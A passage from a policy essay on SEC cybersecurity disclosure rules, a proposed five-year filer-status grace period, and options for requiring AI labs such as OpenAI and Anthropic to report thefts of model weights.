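Opponents of the yearly description object that it gives one risk special treatment. Uyeda (2023) wrote in his dissent that investors would learn far less about how a company handled its other risks, and that the SEC should explain to the public why it ranked cybersecurity above them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) agrees and wants both cyber items repealed. SIFMA adds that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, declined in December 2025 to require separate disclosures about AI risks because the general rules already covered anything material.

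The comparison with AI is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic will have to describe who oversees its defenses against hackers, but no equivalent item requires it to say who oversees the risk that its models misbehave. That risk may well matter more to its future. The SEC could fix this inconsistency equally easily by requiring either more disclosure or less.

Investors who want to keep Item 106 mostly argue that it is too new to judge. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, wants no changes for now, because companies have had little experience with the item and the risks will keep changing as AI develops. It cites a survey in which 56% of chief executives rated the likely impact of cyberattacks on their industry as high.

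Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes further and argues that the SEC should need overwhelming evidence before it treats as immaterial any information it once required companies to disclose. That standard is too strict. Three of the five commissioners voted to adopt Item 106, and their judgment should not bind their successors almost permanently.

The associations also argue that a hacker can learn from the descriptions which officer is responsible for what and then impersonate that person in an email. They add that the descriptions have grown so alike that investors learn little from them. These arguments weaken each other, since a description too generic to help an investor will not help a hacker much either.

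The complaint about sameness is better supported than the other, because Haapamäki and Sihvonen also found that companies' descriptions resembled those of their peers. But it supports rewriting Item 106 as much as repealing it. The SEC could, for instance, ask an AI developer whether theft of its model weights is a material risk and whether an outsider has tested its defenses. Neither answer would tell intruders how to get in, although a "no" to the second question might attract some.

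### What the SEC has done so far

On January 13, 2026, SEC Chair Atkins ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 106 and most other disclosure requirements outside the financial statements, and invited comments until April 13. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he wrote that the regulation has grown "from the size of a gym locker" to that of an AI data center. He did not single out cybersecurity.

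Two weeks later, Uyeda suggested updating six parts of Regulation S-K, including Item 106, according to Morrison (2026) in *SEC’s Uyeda Suggests Areas of Reg. S-K Modernization*. The Council of Institutional Investors quotes him as saying that such requirements were "likely shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Better Markets called it absurd to suggest that the disclosures were meant to shame anyone.

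The effect Uyeda describes is plausible, whether or not it was intended. A company that has to say which board committee oversees cybersecurity may set one up to avoid reporting that it has none. SIFMA suspects that companies have been adopting procedures to match what their peers disclose. At an AI lab, such changes might make the model weights somewhat safer, or they might add a committee without improving security. Either way, Uyeda can fairly object that securities law is supposed to inform investors, not run companies.

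AI has weakened the complaint that disclosures are too long. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Bill Foster told Atkins that an AI could find a crucial footnote in a thousand pages that no human would read. Atkins replied that companies still had to pay lawyers to write those pages. Foster said AI would cut that cost too, and Atkins conceded the point. But AI can't find details that a company left out, and such omissions are the usual problem with Item 106 disclosures.

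As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to either cyber item. It did propose changes to other disclosure rules. In May it proposed rescinding its 2024 climate disclosure rule (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026), and on November 13 it proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executives' pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). *Revisiting Regulation S-K*, a survey of the comments by the law firm Goodwin, found support for both repealing and keeping the cyber items.

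Repeal would take time because the SEC would have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, as Anagnosti and Llewellyn explain. They say a change of policy can be reason enough if the agency addresses the findings behind the old rule. One of those findings was that companies had been slow to disclose breaches, so the SEC would have to explain why that would not happen again or why it no longer considered slow disclosure a problem.

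### The five-year grace period

A separate proposal could affect newly listed AI developers sooner. The SEC sorts public companies into overlapping categories, and small and new companies have lighter duties. On May 19, 2026, it proposed to reduce five categories to two. The top category, *large accelerated filer*, would start at $2 billion of *public float* (the value of the shares outsiders hold) instead of $700 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) adds that a company would have to pass that threshold two years in a row.

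Newly public companies of any size would also stay out of the top category for five years. SpaceX and Anthropic, whose share offerings were the two largest in history, could have the same status as a small manufacturer until 2031. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that if the rules took effect in 2027, companies would reassess their category as of the end of 2026, so those already listed would probably benefit.

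As Cleary Gottlieb and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* describe it, the proposal would not exempt any company from Item 1.05 or Item 106. It would mostly extend the relief that small and newly listed companies now have, and those companies already have to comply with both items.

The best-known relief exempts a company from an auditor's report on its internal control over financial reporting. That report concerns whether the accounts are reliable. The auditor would not normally check whether an engineer could steal model weights, so investors would lose little information about model security without the report.

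The annual report could arrive later, though. Under the current rules, SpaceX and Anthropic will probably enter the top category at the end of 2027 and have to file that year's report within 60 days, by February 29, 2028. The grace period would give them 90 days, until March 30, so each company's second Item 106 description could come a month later. The deadline for reporting an incident would not change.

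The proposal could matter much more if the SEC also exempted smaller companies from the cybersecurity rules, as some commenters want, according to Goodwin. If the SEC exempted every company below the top category, the grace period would free SpaceX from those rules until June 2031 and Anthropic until November 2031. The SEC has not proposed this, but anyone drafting an exemption for small companies would need to check which other companies it would cover.

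The SEC hopes that lighter duties will persuade more companies to list. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites an estimate that, because of reporting requirements, the country had at least 800 fewer public companies by the end of 2019. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026), a coalition of religious and other long-term investors, cites a 2021 study by Michael Ewens and colleagues in reply. The study found that without any regulatory costs, the average likelihood of a listing after 2000 would have been 1.4% instead of 0.95%. That difference accounts for only about 7% of the fall from earlier levels.

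Both estimates cover regulation as a whole and predate the cyber rule, which can only be a small part of the cost. SpaceX and Anthropic listed while Item 1.05 was in force, but they had so much to gain from listing that one disclosure requirement was unlikely to deter them.

### Making large private companies report

None of this affects OpenAI until it lists its shares. ICCR blames the growth of private markets partly on the SEC, which repeatedly widened the exemptions that let companies raise money without reporting publicly. It quotes the law professor John Coffee, who calls the belief that SEC rules keep companies from listing an "irrepressible myth". If they are right, the way to learn more about companies such as OpenAI is to require private companies to disclose more.

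SEC officials have suggested counting the real owners behind investment vehicles, which would push more companies over the 2,000-holder limit. Commissioner Crenshaw wanted very large private companies to disclose more when they raised money. Counting the real owners would subject a lab to the whole reporting system, including quarterly accounts, even if the public mainly wanted to know about its security. Congress could instead apply Item 1.05 alone to frontier developers above a certain revenue. That would be much cheaper, but disclosure would still depend on what investors care about.

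This would have revealed little, and perhaps nothing, about the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum. The company could have defended a decision that the stolen discussions were immaterial. If it had also been required to describe its risks to investors, it could not safely have called a break-in merely possible, so it might have included a sentence as general as the one in SpaceX's prospectus. Attackers would have learned from that sentence only that someone had once got into OpenAI's systems. They would have learned more from a full Form 8-K, possibly including that staff discussed unreleased designs on a forum that an outsider could reach.

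### Reporting any theft of weights

Another approach is to require companies to report a theft whether or not anyone has been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice already does this for companies that sign it. Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included versions of this requirement, but lawmakers dropped them.

In the earlier example, Halden did not have to tell New York about its stolen weights until a patient died, three months after it confirmed the theft. New York's early draft would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm. An agency could have used those three months to warn hospitals.

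A duty limited to model weights would not have required OpenAI to disclose its 2023 breach, because the intruder never reached them. To cover that case, lawmakers would have to include designs and training methods. The EU's rules for cloud companies refer to trade secrets in general, which would also cover customer lists. A narrower rule might cover technical information that would substantially help someone else build a comparable model. OpenAI could still have argued, perhaps correctly, that scattered forum posts did not meet that standard.

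An agency that collected confidential reports from every lab would hold a list of which labs had been robbed and how, which would make the agency an attractive target. A lab could limit its first report to what was taken and leave out how the thief got in. That would protect other companies with the same weakness if the report leaked, but it would also delay a warning that might help them fix it.

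### Confidential first, public later

The banking associations want early reports to stay confidential, and say that investors are better served by an accurate account once the facts are clear. Consumer Reports fears that a company left to judge this for itself may never decide that the facts are clear. A confidential report with a fixed publication date would partly satisfy both, and would fit Healey's view that different readers need different things at different times.

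Existing rules contain much of what a disclosure law for frontier developers would need. Such a law could combine CIRCIA's 72-hour confidential report to CISA with the 120-day limit on the SEC's national-security delay. The developer would have to publish a short notice 120 days after the report, giving the company's name, the date and the kind of material taken.

Of the three designs, this one would have revealed the most about OpenAI, as long as it covered design secrets as well as weights. The government would have heard about the breach in the spring of 2023, and the FBI could have checked the executives' belief that the intruder was a private individual. If OpenAI had reported the breach by the end of April, when it had already told its staff, the public notice would have appeared in late August, about ten months before The New York Times published its story.

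By then, most of what an attacker could learn from a notice would be out of date. If an intruder were still inside or a flaw were still unrepaired, an official would need the power to postpone the notice, but only until a final deadline. Without that deadline, a lab could delay indefinitely by claiming it was still repairing a flaw.

A delayed notice could not replace Item 1.05 for public companies, because investors would trade the companies' shares for four months without knowing about the theft. Private labs have a smaller version of the same problem when employees sell shares to outsiders.

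Any of these duties would also give a lab a reason not to look hard for thefts, since a company cannot report a theft it has not discovered. A lab that keeps poor records of who copies its weights might never discover one. CISA's proposed duty to preserve logs after an incident only helps if the company was already keeping them. A duty to report stolen models would therefore need to come with a duty to record every access to the weights.
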